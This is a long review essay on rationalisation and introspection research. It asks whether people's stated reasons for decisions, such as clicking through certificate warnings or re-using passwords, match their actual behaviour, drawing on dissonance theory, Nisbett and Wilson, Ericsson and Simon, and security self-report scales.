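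Cushman thinks self-perception is an incomplete explanation. People say dissonance is unpleasant, and physiological measures support this. People also become more likely to choose an object again after choosing it once, so more has changed than how they describe themselves. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who study dissonance, report that most researchers now use self-perception to explain cases where people have no strong attitude to begin with, and dissonance for cases where they do. Few people have strong feelings about a particular certificate, so self-perception probably better explains what Owen concludes about the site. Dissonance might still apply if he cares a lot about being careful.

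### Reasons for other people

Jonathan Haidt suggested in 2001 that people making moral judgments often have an intuition first and find arguments for it afterwards. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that reasoning itself evolved mainly to change other people's minds, which would make rationalisation one of its normal uses. Under either theory, people can rationalise a decision without talking to anyone.

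Altay and Mercier defend the social view in a commentary published with Cushman's article. They point to experiments in which people felt less dissonance, and rationalised less, when they had acted in private. In other experiments, asking people to justify their decisions led them to choose differently. For example, having to give reasons made participants in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise option and participants in the United States less likely to. Both changes matched local ideas about what makes a choice respectable.

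These last results concern the choice as well as the explanation, because a person who knows she will have to explain herself may pick whatever is easiest to explain. If the same happens with warnings, a laboratory participant who expects an interview may heed a warning she would dismiss at home.

Altay and Mercier argue that people act on their reasons in private, even if reasons are for other people, because giving a reason is a commitment. When Owen tells the security team that he clicked because he knew the site, he implies that he would have stopped at a site he didn't know. If they catch him clicking through to an unfamiliar site, they will trust him less, so he has a motive to act on the reason he gave.

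### Learning from one's own habits

Cushman argues that people evolved to believe reasons they had made up because doing so helps them plan. In his account, much of what people do comes from instincts shaped by evolution, habits shaped by rewards, and social norms shaped by generations of other people. These contain useful information, but they don't work by weighing beliefs and desires. By inventing a belief that would have made sense of an action, a person can put some of that information into a form that conscious planning can use.

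Cushman's simplest example is a baby that crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the baby then concludes that heights are dangerous, it is wrong about why it pulled back but right about heights. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction".

He compares the process to planning in reverse. In planning, people go from beliefs and desires to an action. In rationalising, they go from the action to the beliefs and desires that would best explain it, given what else they know. The logic is roughly that of Bayes' rule, and some invented numbers show when it would help Owen:

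1. Owen starts out thinking that the odds are 4 to 1 that the site is genuine.
2. He assumes that he would click through a warning on 90 percent of genuine sites and 30 percent of fakes. His click is then three times as probable if the site is genuine. (This figure of 3 is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another.)
3. He multiplies the odds by 3 and concludes that they are 12 to 1.
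4. In fact, he clicks through 95 percent of warnings on genuine and fake sites alike. The true likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds should have stayed at 4 to 1.

He has become more confident without learning anything. His invented reason is useful only if he habitually acts differently on genuine and fake sites.

Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg raise this sort of objection about modern life in general. They accept that people can tune their intuitions on tasks with frequent feedback, such as driving to work, but doubt that they can on rare or complicated ones, such as saving for retirement. Certificate warnings may be frequent, but the feedback is poor. When Owen clicks through, he gets his invoice at once, whereas a thief who captured his password might not use it for months, and Owen might never connect the two events. His habit would then mostly reflect how convenient it is to click.

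Cushman allows for mistaken reactions. Someone who jumps away from a rubber snake needn't conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous, because she can see her mistake. Owen can't see his when a fake website is well made.

### What Cushman's critics got him to concede

The philosophers Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel object that Cushman has left out the usual kind of rationalisation. In their example, a newspaper seller gives Dana $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that he is a fool who shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that he sold her a damp one last week. So she keeps the money, though she would think it plainly wrong if a stranger did the same. Dana finds her reasons before she acts, and self-interest guides the search. If someone refuted those reasons, she would look for others.

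The researcher could test this by showing Owen that he had never visited the site. Owen might then say he doesn't know why he clicked, or he might say that it was only an invoice. The second answer should make the researcher suspicious, but it isn't proof, because people can have more than one real reason.

In his response to the commentaries, Cushman accepts that rationalisation has at least two functions, which he calls self-serving and self-benefitting. He expects the self-serving kind to make reasoning worse and the self-benefitting kind to improve it, and leaves open whether both use the same mental mechanisms. This is a serious limitation for anyone hoping to apply his theory to survey answers, because a researcher would need to know which kind of rationalisation she was looking at.

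Some evidence suggests that the reasons people supply afterwards can be useful. Wim De Neys describes experiments with a well-known puzzle that asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people quickly say ten cents, which is wrong. Some quickly give the right answer, five cents, but can't explain it until they have had time to think. Their explanation is good, although it isn't how they got the answer.

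Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer dispute one of Cushman's examples. He wrote that pregnant women in Fiji avoid certain toxic seafoods simply because it is the norm, and could learn something true by rationalising this as avoiding danger. Dahl and Waltzer found from the interviews in the original study that most of the women already believed the foods were risky, and conclude that the women were acting on reasons. But the interviews can't show whether the belief or the avoidance came first, and the women could have acquired the belief by rationalising, as Cushman describes.

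Pärnamets, Johansson and Hall, the Lund researchers who invented the photograph swap, raised a different problem. They note that some of their participants accept the swapped option and then sincerely say they have no idea why they chose it. They ask whether these participants are irrational, if making up a reason is the rational thing to do.

### How large the effects are

Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, looked at how far people's opinions move in the classic experiments. Festinger and Carlsmith's $1 and $20 groups differed by 1.4 points on an 11-point scale, or about 13 percent. In a 2010 experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, people who wrongly believed they had unconsciously chosen between two holiday destinations changed their ratings by about 0.07 points on a six-point scale, or roughly 1 percent.

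Cushman replies that we should expect small effects in such experiments. Sharot's participants clicked on nonsense words, and the experimenters assigned the "choice" at random, so a sensible person would learn almost nothing from that choice. This defence is fair, but it also means that the experiments give his theory little support.

Stafford's figures also don't show how often stated reasons are false. They measure how much people's attitudes change, and a person can be completely wrong about why he did something without his attitudes changing. Even if Owen trusted the site as much before he clicked as afterwards, "I knew the site" could still be a false explanation for the click.

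### Choosing and valuing

A second classic design is closer to ordinary decisions. In 1956, Jack Brehm had people rate some household items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate them again. Ratings rose for the chosen item and fell for the rejected one, by about 0.9 points on an eight-point scale in Stafford's summary. Dissonance theorists took this as evidence that people justify their choices by revising their preferences.

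In 2010, Chen and Risen showed that the same pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Lee and Holyoak (2021) explain the argument in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*. It depends on any rating being a slightly noisy measure of how much someone likes a thing. Suppose a woman's true liking is 65 for a radio and 55 for a toaster, but she happens to rate both at 60. When she has to choose, she will probably take the radio, because she prefers it. The next time she rates them, her most likely answers are 65 and 55. Her choice only revealed a preference that the first ratings had missed, but because the gap has grown from 0 to 10, choosing the radio seems to have made her like it more.

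Chen and Risen tested this by having people rate the items twice and only then choose. Choosing can't affect ratings that people have already given, but the ratings of the items they went on to choose and reject still moved apart. So choosing didn't cause at least part of the classic effect. Lee and Holyoak cite several later studies that compared the two orders and found that ratings moved further apart when people chose after the first rating and before the second, so choosing does seem to have some effect.

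Their own main experiment produced usable data from 57 people. Each participant rated 100 snacks for overall appeal, nutrition and pleasure, chose one snack from each of 50 pairs of similar value, and rated the snacks again. On all three measures, the ratings within a pair moved apart in favour of the chosen snack, and by more when the choice was difficult. This tended to happen even for nutrition, which sounds like a question of fact.

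In four further experiments, Lee and Holyoak replaced the choice with other tasks, such as judging how similar two snacks were, and found the same general pattern. They concluded that thinking about the options is enough to shift people's valuations. If so, valuations can shift even when people have no decision to defend, contrary to classical dissonance theory.

### Reasons that form during the decision

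Ratings taken before and after a choice can't show when people's opinions changed. But Lee and Holyoak cite other experiments that measured opinions before people had committed to a choice and found that those opinions had already begun to shift. Dan Simon and Keith Holyoak, in their commentary on Cushman, say that most of the shift happens before the decision.

In one account, the mind is a network of considerations in which those that fit together strengthen each other and weaken their rivals. Suppose Owen wants the invoice, half recognises the site and finds the warning a little worrying. Wanting the invoice makes him lean towards clicking. As he leans, the site seems more familiar and the warning less serious, which makes him lean further. By the time he clicks, he sincerely believes he knows the site.

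His answer to the researcher would then be an honest report of what he was thinking before he clicked. It is harder to say whether that thinking caused the click. Wanting the invoice started the process, but he might not have clicked without the growing sense of familiarity. Ellis and Schwitzgebel make a similar point about Dana, who might have handed the money back if she hadn't been able to think of an excuse. Strictly, neither reason is a rationalisation, because both came before the act and may have helped to cause it.

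Researchers disagree about whether such shifts are errors. Simon and Holyoak call them distortions, while Lee and Holyoak describe people as refining their valuations. Either could be right about the snacks. But when Owen sees a warning, the site is either genuine or fake, and wanting his invoice is no evidence of which.

It's also unclear whether any of this happens when people dismiss a warning in a second or two. The snack choosers had unlimited time and were comparing similar options. Someone who has seen the same warning a hundred times may not compare options at all, so reasons of this kind are probably more common when a warning is new or the stakes are obvious.

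### What the theories imply for Owen's answer

The table below gives my best reading of what each theory implies if Owen explains himself under different circumstances. These are inferences, since the theorists weren't writing about security warnings.

| If "I knew the site" comes from... | Different audience | News that the site was fake | Passage of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate memory | Same answer | Same answer | Same until he forgets |
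| Dissonance | Same once his belief has changed | Stronger need to justify the click | Belief appears after the click and lasts |
| Self-perception | Same answer | Little change | Closer to an onlooker's guess as memory fades |
| Justification to others | Answer changes | Answer shifts to a better excuse | Stable once he has said it publicly |
| Learning from habit (Cushman) | Same answer | He may call the click a mistake | Belief lasts and guides later clicks |
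| A shift during the decision | Same answer | Same answer | Belief is present before the click |

If Owen tells the security team that he knew the site and tells a friend that he never reads warnings, his answers fit both the social theory and the possibility that he is lying to the security team. His later behaviour might help to distinguish these explanations. If he believes what he told the team, he should be more cautious on unfamiliar sites even when nobody is watching.

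In a stronger test, researchers could show people a simulated warning, let them decide, and then tell a randomly chosen half that the site was fake before asking everyone for their reasons. The news couldn't have affected a decision already made, so if the two halves gave different reasons, at least some people must have chosen or altered their reasons afterwards, whether sincerely or not. Getting the same reasons from both halves wouldn't show that those reasons were correct.

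A researcher would learn much less by asking Owen again a month later, because the same answer would be consistent with most of the theories. To find out whether his reason formed during the decision, the researcher would have to ask him before he clicked how familiar the site seemed, but the question might make him stop and read the warning.

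## The case that people often know how they chose

Psychologists began disputing Nisbett and Wilson's thesis almost at once. In 1978, Smith and Miller argued that no evidence could refute the thesis as it stood. Nisbett and Wilson can treat a wrong explanation of a choice as evidence that the person has no access to her thinking, and a correct one as a good guess.

Smith and Miller also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that someone like Ines knows what she was attending to, how she felt and what she planned. Suppose that when the update prompt appeared she thought, "I've got a deadline, I'll do it on Friday," and clicked "Later". If that thought was a step in her decision, she can report part of the process. If it was only one of the private facts they accepted she knows, it's unclear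 what else the process consisted of.

The comparison with onlookers was meant to settle such questions, but Smith and Miller thought that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed the experiment with the job applicant's file and found clear evidence that readers had access to how they had judged her. Averages can hide such knowledge. Suppose that spilled coffee makes half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and that every reader correctly reports how it affected her. The average effect and the average report are then both zero. An onlooker who guesses that the coffee makes no difference will match the readers' average, although she is wrong about every one of them.

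*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that Nisbett and Wilson's data don't hold up once one allows for demand characteristics, which are cues to what the experimenter expects. It also describes the comparison with onlookers as confounded. One problem is that two people can reach the same answer in different ways. Ines might remember thinking that she was too busy, while her colleague infers it from watching her. Their matching answers wouldn't show how Ines arrived at hers.

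Comparing people's accounts of their own choices with observers' accounts is more informative when the two differ and the people who chose are right more often. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) cites three studies, published between 1981 and 1989, that found this kind of advantage over observers.

In 1980, Peter White published what he called a refutation of Nisbett and Wilson. He hypothesised that people report a process more accurately when they remember the events that made it up. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed his data and found no evidence for this, nor did it find any in a redesigned experiment with 51 undergraduates. White reviewed the debate in 1988, and Johansson and colleagues credit him with a meticulous summary of its "multiple layers of inconclusiveness".

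### Causes of a decision and steps in a decision

Some of the disagreement is about what would count as a correct explanation. Newell and Shanks, building on a point by Smith and Miller, imagine a shopper who looks at the four pairs of stockings from left to right and prefers each new pair if it seems no worse than the last. Since the pairs are identical, she ends up with the right-most. Position mattered only because it set the order in which she looked, so Newell and Shanks think she would be right to say that she chose on quality and to deny that position influenced her. They compare her to someone who views flats on four successive days and takes Thursday's, since nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

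This is plausible, and Wilson and Nisbett confirmed that shoppers usually looked from left to right. But nobody asked the shoppers whether they were comparing each pair with the one before. Anyone who followed the rule strictly would have chosen the rightmost pair, and some people chose other pairs.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues more generally that sceptics have confused the process of deciding, which people can introspect, with the psychological causes of that process. It also argues that they have mistaken reasoning about a decision, or looking back on it, for introspection. If so, the stocking experiment shows at most that shoppers are bad at identifying causes, and leaves open whether they could observe themselves deciding.

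The argument may support introspection, but it doesn't help much with surveys. Someone redesigning an update prompt wants to know what makes people postpone updates, including causes they never noticed. Perhaps the large blue button made "Later" look like the normal thing to click, and Ines then thought, "I'll do it later." Even if she reported that thought perfectly, the designer wouldn't learn about the button. A questionnaire sent a month later also depends on looking back, which the article distinguishes from introspection.

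### What people can put into words

Smith and Miller had recommended that researchers ask when people have access to their mental processes, rather than whether they do. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed a detailed answer. In their model, short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time, and she can put these into words. Some of them pass into long-term memory, and she may be able to recall them later. She can't remember anything that never entered short-term memory, so if asked about it, she has to infer an answer.

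According to the model, the accuracy of a report depends heavily on how and when a researcher asks for it. Suppose a researcher is sitting beside Owen when the certificate warning appears, and has asked him to say whatever passes through his mind. He might mutter, "Invoice... this thing again... continue." Ericsson and Simon expect that thinking aloud may slow Owen down but won't change his decision much, because he is only voicing what he already has in mind. In one experiment they describe, 40 people thought aloud while learning to discriminate between pairs of letters, and 20 worked in silence. Both groups solved about as many problems, but the people who talked took about 50 percent longer.

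Asking for reasons has different effects. People who are simply thinking aloud generally don't give reasons for what they do, so Owen would have to come up with one, which can change his behaviour. Ericsson and Simon cite experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of discs from one peg to another. Those who had to state a reason for each move found more efficient solutions.

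If the researcher waits a month before asking Owen why, his passing thoughts will have left short-term memory. They may never have reached long-term memory, since Ericsson and Simon estimate that storing a new item there takes eight to ten seconds of processing. A general question, such as "How do you decide whether to trust a site?", adds to the problem because he can answer it from his theories about himself without recalling any occasion. Ericsson and Simon prefer the method of interviewers who asked pilots returning from combat to think of a particular time when they had felt disoriented and describe what they saw, heard or felt.

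Checklists have a similar weakness. If Owen volunteers that he was wondering whether he had used the site before, he probably remembers wondering. If he only ticks a box labelled "I knew the site", the researcher can't tell whether he remembers anything. The items he leaves out are poor evidence too. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone thinking aloud is reliable "only for what it positively contains".

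Practice also makes people less able to report what they do. As a task becomes automatic, its intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory, so a beginner may be able to describe steps that an expert can't.

Under good conditions, people's reports can match their behaviour very closely. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated the rule they were using on each trial, and they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. However, the task consisted of finding and applying a rule that could be put into words, which everyday decisions often don't involve.

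Ericsson and Simon thought their model could explain most of Nisbett and Wilson's results. Many of the questions came too late, or were easy to answer without consulting memory. Others were about something that had never been in anyone's mind, such as how a reader would have reacted to a different version of a passage. In experiments that compare groups, a participant can't remember why she behaved differently from people in the other group, because she never made that comparison. Ericsson and Simon also noticed that in Maier's two-cord experiment, the people who failed to mention his hint were those who said the solution had come to them in a single step.

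This argument risks being circular, because any inaccurate report can be explained by saying that the relevant information never entered short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon admitted that the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed contain little evidence about what people had been attending to, and that they could only speculate about it. Ericsson and Simon's claims about delay, practice and requests for reasons are easier to test.

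Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, trusts a narrower kind of report. He trained people to describe what they were experiencing when a beeper sounded, and never asked them why. Some took half an hour to describe one second, and they often reported experiencing several things at once, such as images alongside words. He concluded that thinking aloud can't capture everything in a person's mind. But a detailed description can still be inaccurate, and Hurlburt acknowledged that his arguments did not prove his method accurate.

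### What a fair test requires

Newell and Shanks set out four requirements for a good measure of what people are aware of. A typical questionnaire about Owen's click would have trouble with all of them:

| Requirement | What it means | Problem in Owen's case |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The report shouldn't depend on things that had no effect on the decision | He may want the researcher to think him careful |
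| Relevance | The question should be about information the person actually used | It may ask about the certificate, which he never considered |
| Immediacy | The question should come during the decision or as soon as possible afterwards | It comes weeks later |
| Sensitivity | The person should have good cues for remembering, ideally those present when he decided | He no longer has the warning in front of him |

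("Reliability" here means freedom from irrelevant influences. It doesn't mean giving the same result each time.)

Newell and Shanks argue that many studies seem to show unconscious influences only because they fail these requirements. They conclude that there is little convincing evidence of such influences in the areas of decision making they reviewed. The requirements apply equally to evidence that people know how they chose. If Owen's questionnaire fails them, a plausible answer from him is not evidence that he knew why he clicked.

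Studies of expert judgment show how much the method of asking can matter. In 1972, Slovic and colleagues compared how important 13 stockbrokers said various facts were with the weights implied by their stock selections, and found a correlation of only 0.34. Later researchers tried a different method with doctors who had decided whether to prescribe a treatment for 130 hypothetical patients, each described by 13 facts. Ten months later, the doctors looked at 12 bar charts, each showing how one doctor had weighted those facts, and picked the three that seemed closest to their own practice. Their picks included their own chart 48 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

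So the doctors knew more about their own decisions than a single set of importance ratings might have shown, but about half of them still failed to identify their own chart. Lagnado and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting by asking people after every prediction how much they had relied on each piece of information. These ratings correlated strongly with the weights implied by the predictions, and in another experiment, asking for ratings didn't change people's overall accuracy.

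### Choosing a home from a table

The most thorough recent test is by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. It reports five studies with 1,144 people, of whom 723 made choices and 421 tried to work out how someone else had chosen.

In two of the studies, people chose between hypothetical rental homes that varied in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third study, people chose between real films described by nine ratings, and had to watch a trailer for one of the films they had picked. Everybody made 100 choices and had to wait seven seconds before each one. The instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it. Afterwards, they reported how much each attribute had mattered.

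A smaller example with invented numbers shows how the researchers could check these reports. Suppose that Ines is choosing between two homes and cares about three attributes. Each home has a score from 0 to 1 on each attribute:

| | Size | Quiet | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much Ines cares | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Home A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Home B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If Ines uses all this information, she multiplies each score by how much she cares and adds up the results. Home A gets 0.72 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.88, and home B gets 0.32 + 0.45 + 0.16 = 0.93, so she should lean towards B. But she might take one of three shortcuts:

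- She could consider only the most important attribute. Home A is larger, so she would choose A.
- She could treat every attribute she cares about as equally important. The totals would be 1.4 for A and 2.1 for B, so she would choose B.
- She could ignore how large the differences are and give each attribute's full weight to whichever home is better on it. Home A would get 0.8 for size, and home B would get 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so she would choose A.

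People are also inconsistent, so the researchers' models turn the gap between two totals into a probability. If Ines uses all the information, the probability that she chooses B is 1/(1 + e^(-k × 0.05)), where 0.05 is the gap and k measures how consistent she is. If k is 4, the probability is 55 percent. A gap ten times as large would raise it to 88 percent.

One choice reveals little about Ines, but after 100 choices a computer can estimate which weights and which method best fit her choices. Suppose it recovers the weights in the table, and Ines reports 0.9 for size, 0.5 for quiet and 0.4 for the kitchen. The correlation between her report and the estimate is 0.94. If an observer guesses that her weights are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, the correlation between that guess and the estimate is only 0.19.

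Here are the real results, with the observers' correlations worked out from the differences that Morris and colleagues report:

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
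| Average correlation for observers | About 0.63 | Not tested | About 0.32 |
| Reported the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which made their weights easy to report, but the correlations were nearly as high without these people. Morris and colleagues also found that people were fairly accurate about their three most important attributes, not just good at naming the ones they had ignored.

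People knew less about their method. Those who had used a given shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who hadn't. Most people got some part of their method wrong, but they did much better than guessing, which would have identified the whole method about 17 percent of the time. Only 40 percent of people used the full weighing-up that earlier researchers had assumed everyone used, and Morris and colleagues think this assumption made people seem less self-aware than they were.

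Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. Their average prediction for the method was 36 percent, which was almost exactly right.

### Introspection or a good guess

The observers had a much better chance of being accurate than Nisbett and Wilson's onlookers, who never saw the job applicant's file. Each observer watched all 100 of one person's choices, with the same seven-second wait, and earned more money for describing them accurately. The people who made the choices got no bonus for accuracy, yet they were clearly more accurate about their own weights than the observers were. They were also 24 to 35 percent more likely to identify the whole method correctly.

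This is good evidence that people know something about their choices that others can't infer from watching, but it doesn't prove that they observed themselves choosing. Ines may have known for years that she hates small homes, and she could report that without remembering anything about the experiment. Morris and colleagues think such knowledge is unlikely to explain choosers' whole advantage over observers. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and race. But two people of the same age and background can have very different feelings about kitchens, so such knowledge might still explain all of the advantage.

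For many surveys, it wouldn't matter how people know what drives their choices. If Ines can say accurately that size matters most to her, an estate agent can use the answer whether she got it from introspection or from long experience of her own tastes. The distinction matters when something influences her that she has no reason to suspect.

The experiments weren't designed to detect influences such as position. The researchers shuffled the order of the attributes and of the two options, so any effect of position would have appeared only as inconsistency in people's choices, and participants didn't have to report it. A participant could therefore have reported perfectly how much weight she gave each attribute while being as unaware of the effect of position as the stocking shoppers were. Morris and colleagues suggest testing this by using subtle visual cues to change how people choose and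 seeing whether they can report the change.

Accuracy also varied widely between people, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the many traits the researchers measured reliably predicted accuracy, including how introspective people said they were. On this evidence, a survey researcher can't identify the respondents whose accounts are accurate by asking how well they know themselves.

A student thesis on food choices, *What You Bring to the Table* (Farber, 2026), found much less self-knowledge. In it, 471 people made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, then ranked the attributes. Only 12.9 percent put first the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices, when guessing would have produced about 11 percent. This is weak evidence against Morris and colleagues, because their simulations indicated that they needed about 100 choices to measure accurately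 how much weight a person gave each of nine attributes. With 27 choices, the analysis could easily have misidentified the top attribute of someone who knew it. More than half of the participants also showed no systematic strategy, so some may not have had a stable top attribute to report.

### From homes to warnings

Owen's encounter with the certificate warning was very different from choosing a home in these experiments. He had no table listing how familiar the site was, how urgently he needed the invoice and how likely an attack was, and nobody made him wait seven seconds or told him to notice how he was deciding. If he clicked within a second or two, he had time for only a few steps of thought, and he may have skipped even those if he has clicked through hundreds of warnings before. By Ericsson and Simon's account, he may have almost nothing to remember.

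A researcher would also be asking him about one decision, whereas the home choosers described a pattern across 100. People can be right about the pattern without being able to explain a particular choice. Ines could truthfully say that size matters most to her, but that can't be why she chose home B, because B is the smaller home.

The results probably apply better to slower security decisions, such as choosing a password manager after comparing prices and features. Someone who spends a minute thinking over an unfamiliar app's request for her contacts may also be able to report what she considered, especially if the researcher asks immediately and shows her the request again. Even then, her answer would be better evidence of what she considered than of how the screen's design affected her.

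If Owen clicked quickly when a warning appeared, a researcher could ask him straight away what he remembers thinking and allow "nothing" as an answer. If he says he was thinking about the invoice, his answer is probably worth believing. But he may have to guess whether he would have stopped at an unfamiliar site.

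## How well survey answers match recorded behaviour

People may be wrong about why they click through security warnings and still know that they do it. A few teams have checked what people say they do by installing monitoring software on volunteers' computers and giving the same volunteers a questionnaire.

*Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017), by Wash, Rader and Fennell, compared six weeks of recorded behaviour with survey answers from 122 people. The answers correlated with the records for relatively few behaviours, mostly ones that require people to take a specific action regularly. People did not accurately report several others that the researchers considered important. Wash, Rader and Fennell think this is because security is almost never people's main task, so many security behaviours aren't noticeable enough to report.

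They also counted any correlation other than zero as a success, which is a low standard. With 122 people, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass a standard statistical test, but a correlation that small means the answers account for only about 3 percent of the variation in what people do.

### Averages and rankings

A correlation shows whether the people who report doing more of something really do more of it. It doesn't show whether the answers are right on average. Suppose a survey asks four students how many websites they use their favourite password on, and they answer in one of two ways (the numbers are invented):

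| | True number | If everyone halves it | If they mix it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Second student | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| Third student | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Fourth student | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Average | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Correlation with the truth | | 1.00 | -0.63 |

The mixed-up answers are better for estimating how common re-use is, because their average is right, but the halved answers are better for finding the students most at risk.

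Average self-reports can be too high or too low, even for the same people using the same website. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) cites research in which Facebook users overestimated how long they spent on the site but underestimated how often they visited it. Vanity probably doesn't explain the overestimate, since few people want to seem to spend longer on Facebook than they do. The paper's own study of TikTok took people's usage from logs and asked them only how they felt about it, which logs don't record.

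### What students said about their passwords

Wash, Rader and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Password Choices*, tested two survey questions against six weeks of data from 134 students at a large university in the American Midwest. They excluded computer science and engineering students. The 2016 study is probably not independent of the 2017 study. Twelve of the 134 students skipped one of the questions, leaving 122, and the 2016 paper gives its sample as 122 at one point.

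Each student installed a browser plug-in. When the student typed a password, the plug-in scored its complexity and scrambled it before sending anything to the researchers. The researchers could therefore see when a student used the same password on two websites without learning the password itself.

The complexity score, called entropy, is the password's length multiplied by log₂ of the number of possible characters for each position. For example, a password of eight letters in mixed upper and lower case has 52 possible characters per position, so its score is 8 × 5.70 = 45.6 bits. Replacing one letter with a digit increases the set to 62 characters and the score to 47.6 bits. The average password in the study scored about 49 bits.

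The first question asked how often students "use good passwords", from never (1) to always (5), and the average answer was 4.09. The correlation between students' answers and the average entropy of their passwords was 0.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.35. Students who answered one step higher had passwords about 1.8 bits stronger on average, which is slightly less than the gain from that single digit.

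The second question asked students how often they used different passwords for different accounts. Students who said they did so more often used each password on fewer websites, but the correlation was only -0.12 and could easily be chance. A more detailed analysis, which allowed for password managers and the special role of the university password, found a statistically significant link, with each step up the scale going with 0.3 fewer websites per password. Wash and colleagues concluded that students could report re-use "somewhat accurately", which seems to overstate how accurate the answers were.

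As a group, the students seem to have been fairly candid about re-using passwords. Their average answer was 2.97, or "sometimes", and 85 percent typed fewer different passwords than the number of websites they typed them into, so they must have re-used at least one. But their answers were not much help in distinguishing heavy re-users from light ones.

Part of the trouble may be the wording. "Use good passwords" doesn't specify which passwords, so Wash and colleagues tried several ways of summing up each student's passwords to see which best matched the answers:

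| What the student may have had in mind | Correlation with the answer |
|---|---|
| Their strongest password | 0.12 |
| Their weakest password | 0.07 |
| The average of their different passwords | 0.19 |
| The average across their websites | 0.23 |
| The average across every time they typed one | 0.16 |

The researchers inferred that students had thought about their websites and averaged the strength of the passwords they used there. That is plausible, but the sampling error on each of these correlations is nearly 0.09, so the correlations might well have come out in a different order with another 134 students.

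The plug-in data also cast doubt on people's claims in earlier interviews that they re-use passwords mainly on accounts that matter little. These students tended to re-use the passwords they typed most often, and they re-used their stronger passwords slightly more than their weaker ones. On average, a student's university password also worked on 3.2 websites unrelated to the university, although the university's advice page opened with an instruction not to do this.

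### The case for security questionnaires

The Security Behavior Intentions Scale has done better in experiments. SeBIS has 16 items, which form four sub-scales. In *Behavior ever follows intention?* (2016), Egelman, Harbach and Peer report three experiments that linked each sub-scale to a matching behaviour:

- People who scored high on awareness were more likely to identify a phishing website, a fake site built to steal information.
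- People who scored high on passwords created ones that were harder to crack quickly.
- People who scored high on updating were more likely to apply software updates.
- People who scored high on securing their devices were more likely to lock their phones.

The experiments gave the scale a good chance of matching behaviour, because they compared a small group of questions with one closely related behaviour. Locking a phone is also the sort of specific, regular action that people reported most accurately in the 2017 study. The password result is harder to reconcile with the students' correlation of 0.19. The results may differ because the researchers tested different passwords. Wash and colleagues point out that many people create passwords differently for a study than for themselves.

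Other security questionnaires have weaker support because researchers tested them against questionnaires rather than recorded behaviour. *Smartphone Security Behavioral Scale* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.40 with SeBIS among 66 people. Strangely, the smartphone scale's two halves had correlations of only about 0.02 and 0.06 with SeBIS's questions on securing devices. *A Self-Report Measure of End-User Security Attitudes (SA-6)*, by Faklaris, Dabbish and Hong, found that answers to its six attitude questions correlated with what people said they intended to do and had recently done. Such agreement is ambiguous, because people who flatter themselves on one questionnaire will probably do so on another.

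Some security researchers would rather not measure intentions at all. *Individual and Contextual Variables of Cyber Security Behaviour* (2024) quotes Crossler and colleagues, who wrote in 2013 that in protecting computers "it is the behavior that matters". It adds that researchers often measure intentions at an abstract level. For example, a person can sincerely intend to be careful online without having decided whether to open the next attachment they receive.

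### Asking about more things

Sawaya, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A High Coverage Cybersecurity Scale Predictive of User Behavior*, thought that SeBIS predicted behaviour imperfectly because it left too much out. They started with 374 pieces of security advice that experts had rated for an earlier project, and kept those that all the experts considered accurate, that the experts expected to reduce risk by at least 40 percent, and that ranked in the top half for priority. After dropping advice that overlapped or applied to few people, they had 45 questions, which they cut to 20 with the help of a survey of 299 people. Respondents say how often they follow each piece of advice, or choose "N/A" if it doesn't apply to them or they don't understand it.

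The team checked the new scale, ESBS, on another 500 people. They then collected browser data from 672 more and tried to predict from questionnaire answers whether people cleared their browsing history, whether they kept different activities in separate browsers or profiles, and whether they kept their operating system up to date.

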